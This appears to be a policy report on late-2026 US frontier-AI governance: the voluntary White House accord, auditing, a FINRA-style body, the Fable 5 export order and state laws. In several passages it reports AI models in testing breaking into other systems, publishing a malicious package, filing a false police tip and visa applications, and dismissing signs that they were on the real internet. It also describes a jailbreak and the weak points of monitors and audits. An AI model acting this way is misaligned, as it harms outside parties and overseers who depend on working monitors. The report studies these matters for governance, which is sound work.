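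Since the act's six-week lapse in 2025, Congress has relied on short extensions, including one that runs only to December 2026. During a lapse, information that companies shared earlier stays protected and sharing remains legal, but lawyers have to examine each new exchange under ordinary antitrust, privacy and liability law. This slows a process that is useful mainly because it is fast. Short extensions also discourage companies from building permanent links to a new clearinghouse.

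### Voluntary and compulsory reports

A compulsory reporting deadline would have shortened some of the delays of 2026, though by less than one might expect. If a law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the Philadelphia police would have heard about the false tip by October 1 instead of October 7, still 75 days after the model sent it. A deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look for incidents. To shorten the time before discovery, which was the longer part of the delay, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their tests, for instance by checking every internet connection as it happens.

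Mandatory reporting could be more complete than voluntary reporting, which lets each company decide what to search for and what is serious enough to report. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January break-in. Its September assessment, after a much larger search, reported no further cases as serious as the four break-ins. That did not rule out less serious cases such as the visa applications and the false tip, which became public a month later. A regulator could set one definition for every developer and punish those that leave incidents out. The definition could still be too narrow. The reporting duty in the 2023 order, for example, would not clearly have covered accidents like these.

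It is less clear whether voluntary or mandatory reports would be more candid. Anthropic's voluntary accounts include much that a lawyer might have advised it to omit, such as the transcript of the worst incident. In July, the company described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as intended. In September, it withdrew much of this explanation because further tests showed that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

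A company that must report under threat of a penalty may disclose only the minimum and describe every fact in the most defensible way. For this reason, aviation authorities offer some protection to people who report their own mistakes. Voluntary reports also carry legal risk, since knowingly lying to federal officials about an important fact is a crime even when the law did not require the report.

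Speed and accuracy conflict under either system, but developers could send two reports. In the first, within hours or days, they would tell victims and officials which systems the model had reached and how. In the second, they would explain the cause after investigating it. Anthropic's July account was good enough to serve as the first report, even though part of its explanation was wrong.

Someone also has to check the second report. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with a possible extension, to investigate the four break-ins. METR can see records from outside the period of the break-ins and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The arrangement has already improved the record, because Anthropic found the missing tests while preparing material for METR. But Anthropic chose the investigator and agreed the terms, and another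 developer could decline to have an investigator.

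## Internal controls, outside auditors and shared standards

Anthropic brought in METR after its models had already broken into other organisations' systems. Under the accord of September 29, 2026, outsiders would routinely check a company's safeguards. This is one of the accord's four layers of controls and audits, each described in a single sentence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord almost in full.

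Five chief executives signed the accord with Trump: Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, xAI's Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI. Trump then published the accord on his social media platform, Truth Social, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). According to Hindustan Times, several other guests at the White House that day did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella; Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos; Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD; and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments.

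The accord is about companies "training and deploying frontier models". A briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), points out that far more companies deploy such models than train them. Microsoft and Amazon both sell access to other developers' frontier models, so a broad reading of the accord would include part of their business, but neither company has promised anything under it. A new developer that caught up with the signatories would also be free to ignore it. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that courts might eventually treat the four layers as normal good practice, even for companies that never signed, but this would require lawsuits and could happen only over time.

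### The four layers

The first layer is "robust internal controls" that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Because the promise covers training, it applies to models that have not reached customers, which the government's pre-release reviews may miss.

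The text does not define "robust", and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks which agency or document would decide whether a company's controls qualify. One developer might block every network connection that its staff have not approved, while another might read a sample of its agents' records once a week. Both could call their controls robust, but probably only the first would have stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its malicious package.

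In the second layer, an internal team at each company checks that the controls work and that problems get fixed. Banks have similar teams, called internal audit. A good team would try to defeat the controls, for instance by having an agent attempt a harmless break-in to see whether the monitor raises an alarm. The text does not specify how large the team should be, which records it can see or whether it can halt a training run. Because the team's members work for the company they are judging, they may also find it hard to tell colleagues that a launch has to wait.

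The third layer is the outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This could be an easy test to pass, because the company decides what is intended. A monitor designed to catch half of all attempted break-ins would pass if it caught half. The auditor also judges the controls, not the model, so a good result would not mean the model was safe to release.

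National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists other omissions from the text, including the auditor's qualifications, standards of independence, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. Business Standard notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor either. Two companies could therefore both announce successful audits after quite different examinations, and their customers could not compare the audits.

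The Cato Institute sees some advantages in this freedom. Companies can choose specialists without waiting for the government to license them, and an auditor may find a flaw in a company's procedures before anyone gets hurt. If an accident happens, the audit records could help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board of directors. It receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure the company fixes what they find. The National Law Review calls this potentially significant because a company can have strong financial reasons to release a model with known problems, and directors can overrule managers who want to do so. But the text does not specify what the committee should do about a serious finding, so it could delay a release or accept a promise to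 repair the model afterwards.

The committee would have more power if it hired the auditor itself. American law requires this for companies listed on a stock exchange, where a committee of independent directors chooses the financial auditor, sets the fee and supervises the work. The accord only asks the company to "partner" with an auditor, so the managers responsible for the controls could choose who examines them. The committee's independence also depends on who can remove its members. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any of its directors.

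The accord says problems should be "remediated" but sets no deadline. After a bad audit, a company does not have to withdraw the model or tell the government or its customers. According to the Cato Institute, the accord does not say whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

Because the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, the public may have to trust the companies' account of them, according to the National Law Review. This fits poorly with the accord's claim that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology. A company could publish the auditor's name, what the auditor was able to examine, the overall finding and any unresolved problems without helping an attacker.

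### Shared standards and possible laws

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This could fix the weakness in the third layer, since an auditor could compare each company's controls with a common standard instead of the company's own intentions. For example, the six companies might agree that a monitor must catch at least 99% of simulated break-ins on a shared set of tests. However, the accord sets no timetable for agreeing on a standard and gives outsiders no role in writing it. The companies' lawyers will watch these meetings closely because, according to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

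In the accord, the companies and Trump say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Crowell & Moring read this as declining to support legislation now. The National Law Review finds it the most interesting sentence in the document because Congress could keep the four layers and add missing rules, such as those on auditors' independence and reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already contains many of the accord's principles, and some states have passed laws on AI audits or auditors.

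The signatories promised to take the steps whether or not a law requires them. They might still come to prefer a law, because it would impose the same costs on rivals that have not signed.

### The dates set on December 3

The accord contained no deadlines. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies accepted four deadlines at their December meeting with the task force. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the sentence on technical controls more fully. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* explains that the White House listed SpaceX among the participants because Musk's xAI is now part of that company.

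| Step | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | "Agreed to" |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | "Agreed to" |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls in place | January 31, 2027 | "Committed to" |
| Hold a board-committee meeting to review compliance with the accord | January 31, 2027 | "Will aim to" |

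A company that misses a date it "committed to" has broken a public promise, but one that says it "will aim to" hold a meeting has kept its word even if it tries and fails. The White House oddly used the weakest wording for the board review, although a company controls its directors' calendar and could easily arrange a meeting within two months.

Semafor, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. That is fair, because there are now deadlines, so outsiders can at least tell whether a company is late. But the deadlines require less than the accord seems to promise. In September the companies committed to working controls, and by the end of December they need only announce a plan for the technical ones. The published accounts of the meeting don't name any auditors or give a date by which the technical controls must work or an auditor must finish a first assessment.

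The order of the steps is also awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would later be judging its own advice. If the auditor started on December 31 and the board committee met on January 31, the auditor would have only 31 days for its assessment, so the first reviews will probably depend mostly on the companies' internal teams.

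### Why a frontier model is harder to audit than accounts

AI auditors have little of what financial auditors rely on. A financial auditor compares a company's books with evidence such as bank statements, invoices and warehouse stock. Detailed accounting rules set out how the company should record each item. The auditor needs a licence, and in the United States a federal oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

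Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models. Nguyen, a former NSA official, and Duffy are at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Tabassi was previously NIST's chief AI adviser. The three point out that benchmarks stop being informative once most models score near the top, and that evaluators often report results without saying how uncertain those results are.

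This uncertainty can be large. If an auditor stages 200 break-in attempts and the company's monitor catches 190, the measured success rate is 95%, but by the usual statistical method the true rate could plausibly be between about 91% and 97%. The monitor might therefore miss as few as 3 attempts in 100 or as many as 9. Even this range assumes that the staged attempts resemble real ones, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test.

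A developer can also retrain a model, give it new tools or alter its safeguards the week after an audit, whereas last year's financial accounts stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend certifying a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. This gives some support to the accord's focus on controls, although an auditor would have to repeat the audits.

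Another problem is that outside evaluators get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and separately for each release, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The company can thus decide what evaluators see and whether they return for the next model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators learn too little if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. With access to the weights and the calculations inside the model, they can search for failures more efficiently and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Documents about the training data and the company's own tests help them decide where to look.

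The most important evidence for the accord's audits may be a company's internal records. An auditor cannot tell from the public version of a chatbot whether the company would notice one of its agents breaking into another firm during training. To find out, the auditor would have to see the monitoring system, run agents under it and read the alerts. Companies have good reason to guard these systems, because a leak could show an attacker how to avoid detection, but an auditor without access has to rely largely on what the company says.

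In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from limited audits of a particular system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Publishing the level would help customers judge how much to rely on an audit. Any of the four levels would satisfy the accord, which calls only for an "independent" assessment.

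Few people are qualified to audit frontier AI developers, and most of them work for AI companies. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. Even an auditor that can pay this much may lose staff to the companies it examines. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason not to annoy it.

The audited company pays for the audit. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and many securities with the highest ratings later failed. An AI auditor would face similar pressure, perhaps more, because there are only six signatories and losing one as a client could mean losing a large share of its income.

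Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have approved misleading accounts, Congress created a federal board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and restricted the consulting work they can sell to the companies they audit. The accord has no equivalent of either safeguard.

The difficulties also depend on one another. An auditor needs a standard to apply, and needs access to apply it well. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which relied on outside audits, had a similar flaw, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute's commentator wrote that the proposal read as a list of obligations but was "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

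### A self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation, which Nguyen has suggested, could take on some of this work. It is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government agency. In October, Nguyen included industry self-regulation among his priorities for the task force. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up such an organisation for safety and security standards.

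The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities such as shares for their customers. A broker that deals with the American public generally has to join. FINRA collects fees from its members, writes rules on matters such as how they must treat customers, and sends examiners to inspect their records. It can fine, suspend or expel a broker that breaks the rules. Expulsion is a serious threat because a broker that has to be a member cannot keep trading outside FINRA.

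FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. When FINRA wants a new rule, it sends the SEC a draft, and the SEC asks the public for comments and decides whether to approve it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. This oversight makes it harder for the largest brokers to write rules that suit only themselves. A broker that thinks a penalty is unfair can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

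Government approval also gives the rules legal force, since US constitutional law does not let a private body impose binding rules on its own authority. If FINRA neglects its duties, the SEC can punish FINRA or act directly against a broker. Thomas thinks this threat gives a self-regulatory organisation a reason to keep working, because its members would rather write a rule themselves than have the agency write it.

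An AI version had gained powerful supporters before the accord. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would join voluntarily at first, but would later have to pass the review to offer a model in the United States. Nadella, Altman and Musk praised his recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Bessent had helped to develop. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also counts the Republican senator Dave McCormick among the supporters, and describes the search for a middle option between free markets and direct government control.

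Thomas, who proposed such a body in April, gives the most detailed design. Membership would be compulsory for any American developer with a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold in the 2023 order. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Members would elect the industry's representatives to the board, and independent members would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board has a similar balance, with 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

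Examiners would review a developer's practices, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff would use them. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the examinations, so no developer could threaten to stop paying after a bad result.

Bessent's plan would reportedly make the SEC the supervisor. Thomas doubts this is the best choice because, although the SEC knows how to oversee such bodies, it lacks the expertise to judge cyber and biological dangers. He would build a new supervising agency from part of CAISI.

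Nguyen and colleagues support a body of this kind but would divide the work further. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of deciding what counts as safe. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests. Any funding agreement would also guarantee the evaluators several years of access to the companies' models, including those used internally, so that a company could not withdraw funding or access after an unwelcome finding.

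They also warn that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that its findings could themselves be secret information about weapons. They therefore want rules from the start on which findings are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified.

Critics have called self-regulatory organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state", run by secretive private bodies that are hard to hold to account. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) repeats that criticism from an article the newspaper had published a year earlier, but argues that the model may still suit AI because federal rulemaking is too slow. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding and much higher pay.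 He favours a self-regulatory organisation because Congress has set up several and has never given an ordinary agency all of those advantages.

Clayton can encourage companies to form such a body, but only Congress can make membership compulsory. Thomas suggests that, until Congress does so, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version with protection from antitrust suits. CAISI would approve its testing guidelines, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow them.

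## What makes companies comply with a voluntary scheme

Officials can press a developer to keep a legally unenforceable promise by refusing to buy its products, restricting its exports or prosecuting it under older laws. Companies also have their own reasons to comply, such as avoiding bad publicity, reassuring investors or heading off a stricter law. Events in 2026 tested several of these incentives, beginning with export controls.

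### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the voluntary testing order, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive security work and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. Those safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

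Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent (Fortune, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

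On June 12 officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat but no details. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

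Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic ran the tests and chose Moussouris, but the government has published no evidence contradicting the test results or her account.

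According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to the company said it had revoked the access without needing a threat.

On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after more than 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

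Anthropic announced several commitments to the government at the same time. It would give officials expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help the evaluators. It would also report significant jailbreaks quickly, join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws and supply computing power for government research. Neither side has published a document making these commitments a condition of the models' return. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what the company had to do to satisfy officials. Anthropic described the commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work, but it had little room to refuse them while its best products were off the market.

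### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, in which its export-control bureau, BIS, privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for the order, because the order also covered British and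 Canadian users.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights or the code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

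Commerce could reply that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign developer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Existing rules let a company show a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without that counting as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), however, considered the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

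No court appears to have settled the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left little for a judge to decide. Congress has also exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the ordinary court review of agency action, so a company challenging such a letter has to rely on narrower arguments, such as the claim that Commerce exceeded its powers.

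### How voluntary the scheme is now

The June order disclaims compulsory licensing, but this does not limit what Commerce can do under other laws. The letter was therefore compatible with the order's text, even though Anthropic suddenly needed a licence to serve much of the world.

Fear of export controls is probably the best single explanation for the industry's cooperation that summer. One person familiar with the matter told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the connection himself at a House hearing in July, saying companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). By then OpenAI had already agreed, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

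However, a threat encourages cooperation only if companies that cooperate are safe from it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards and, according to a source close to the company, had told officials the release date several times without hearing an objection. Administration officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the June order. But agencies had until August to write the voluntary framework, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow on June 9.

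Another developer might therefore conclude that it should answer officials' calls quickly and agree with them, which is different from testing its models more carefully. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy."

The threat may also weaken over time. A developer that learned to verify its users' nationality could obey a similar letter and keep selling to Americans, or a court could rule that remote access is not an export.

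### The government as a customer

The main test of government purchasing as a way to make companies comply came before the export controls. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the terms.

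The pressure failed, at least on that point. The disputed $200 million contract was small for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May. A smaller developer that depended on public contracts might have given in.

The Pentagon was also using its buying power to remove a developer's restrictions. Agencies could instead use it for safety, for instance by buying only from developers that had passed an outside audit. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for AI suppliers, which applies only to companies selling to the state, as an example of how purchasing standards can shape expectations across a market.

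Investors may have more influence than government buyers. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a public share sale shortly before the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of officials turning off the company's models again, could obstruct the sale. This could explain why Anthropic promised the government so much in June after resisting the Pentagon for months, though the new export controls are enough to explain it on their own.

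### Enforcing existing law

Kupor, the task force's vice chair, wants to hold developers to existing laws. The News International reports that the task force will focus more on deriving standards for developers from existing criminal and civil law than on assessing frontier models' abilities. In his October 12 interview, Kupor said companies that believe they are releasing harmful products they cannot control should take those laws seriously, according to MeriTalk.

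Of the agencies he hopes to involve, the SEC could matter most to developers about to sell shares, because misleading investors about something important can lead to a fraud case. A false claim in a share prospectus about safety controls might be grounds for one. The FTC's inquiry into escaped AI agents already puts some pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, since an investigation takes up a company's time and adds legal fees even if it ends without a charge.

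The Justice Department set up its task force in an October 13 memorandum, which it announced on November 5. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it when they open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair, said the department would use its legal tools as a deterrent and press companies to maintain safeguards on their systems' behavior, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

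The memorandum is mostly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters, but the National Law Review notes that the task force will also write guidance on evaluating companies' compliance measures. Federal prosecutors already consider such measures when deciding whether to charge a company. A developer with working controls and a candid audit might get more lenient treatment if one of its models later broke the law, which gives developers a practical reason to keep the accord's promises.

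Clayton said in September that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Legal experts doubt that these laws fit AI developers. For instance, the main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would be hard to apply to Anthropic's break-ins because nobody at the company appears to have intended them.

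Ropes & Gray mention a further complication, *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for an improper purpose had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database. The same reasoning might protect someone whose AI agent had a valid login but misused the information it found.

Product liability comes mostly from state law, and injured people bring the lawsuits, so Clayton and Kupor cannot enforce it themselves. The person suing usually has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have disagreed for decades about whether software is a product. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and attacks a hospital, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm and that no known design stops every jailbreak. Many cyberattacks cause only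 financial losses, which product-liability law often does not cover.

A voluntary scheme could make some of these lawsuits easier to win. Ropes & Gray and the Cato Institute both expect courts to demand whatever level of caution becomes common practice. If five developers had outside audits and a sixth did not, the sixth would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful.

### Broken promises as deception

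The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, which could give some voluntary promises legal force. The FTC generally has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It has often applied this rule to privacy promises. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking such promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so a developer might pay little until it broke a promise a second time.

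The accord's signatories agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. If a company falsely announced that it had done so, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. The FTC would also have a weak case against a company that missed the deadline but had sincerely meant to meet it and admitted the delay. The FTC could not easily use the false police tip or the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October, because the models had submitted them before the company signed the accord.

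The FTC does not appear to have brought such a case over the accord, and Ferguson's place on the task force may make one less likely. If state attorneys general sued under similar state laws instead, companies would probably make vaguer promises, like the one to "aim to" hold a board review by January 31.

### Oversight by phone call

After Trump called off the signing of the first draft order in May, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that officials would end up overseeing AI through private conversations. They pointed out that the draft asked little of companies, since it mostly told agencies to improve their own defences and its review of models was voluntary. They argued that if a few last-minute calls could stop even that, the draft's opponents were objecting to the government having any settled role at all.

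Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that even if the order were stopped, officials would still get access to AI models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. When a serious AI-enabled cyberattack came, they expected the White House, lacking an orderly process, to improvise under political pressure and probably go too far. In their view, opponents of careful review were therefore choosing panicked regulation later. They wanted Congress to provide stability.

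They conceded that the draft could delay releases and let officials favour certain companies as trusted partners. CAISI might also lack the staff for the work, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

Trump signed a revised order a week after the essay appeared, so the administration was more willing to accept a settled process than the authors had feared. But the letter to Anthropic came ten days after that, and it fits their warning about improvisation well, although no attack had occurred. In May a phone call had helped to stop an order, and in June another one preceded a global shutdown. Kessler denied that Commerce had acted because of a call and said that it had evaluated the risks. He also said that the letter had not gone through a review by other agencies, and that none was required. (Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, according to an author note in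 Lawfare, but the essay predates the letter.)

Informal oversight favours people officials already know. Jassy could reach the Treasury secretary the same day, but a small company that had built its product on Fable 5 got no warning before it lost access.

With published rules, every developer would have known which kinds of jailbreak justify withdrawing a model. Published reasons would have let outsiders check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than models that stayed on sale. Without those reasons, nobody can rule out the suspicion, which Kahn reports, that the administration was punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute. An appeal could have corrected a mistake before customers had spent more than two weeks without the model. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) calls the result "vibe policymaking" and argues that the government should establish who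 decides, on what evidence, and with what notice and recourse.

Flexibility also has a serious case in its favor. Commerce acted about a day after Jassy's call, whereas BIS still had not finished its reporting rule four months after proposing it in 2024, when Trump revoked the order behind it. A published threshold can soon become outdated, and a detailed explanation of a jailbreak may help attackers. Private talks also let Commerce restore access in stages as Anthropic improved its safeguards. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

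These advantages matter most in the first days of an emergency. Commerce could send a private letter at once, then publish its standard and hear an appeal within a few weeks. Mayer Brown notes that BIS already has a holding category in its export-control list, where it could publish the technical features it is concerned about. Bailey suggests a scale of severity with a fixed response for each level.

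Anthropic has begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. But the company proposed these criteria after the shutdown and has an interest in low scores, so officials would need independent evaluators to do the scoring before tying any legal power to it.

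## How formal regulation differs

In June 2026 Anthropic learned from a private letter what the Commerce Department wanted and that disobeying could bring penalties. A statute sets out requirements and penalties publicly and in advance. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed such statutes for frontier developers, but Congress has not.

### Three state laws

California acted first, with SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Academics and policy experts led the group, so it was not a working group of companies and officials. It reported in June 2025, and SB 53 sought to turn its recommendations into law, according to a California State Assembly analysis that calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect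 on January 1, 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. The total includes computing power used for later changes to the model, so a developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 2 × 10²⁵ for retraining has made a frontier model. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

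These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use, how they involve outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

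As with the accord, the company writes its own promises, but the California attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its framework. A company can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including models that are never sold. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the authorities and can sue an employer that retaliates, a right that no federal voluntary scheme gives them.

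The public learns less than officials do because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. However, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year from January 1, 2027, and the first should give some idea of how many incidents developers reported in 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of these definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules without another statute.

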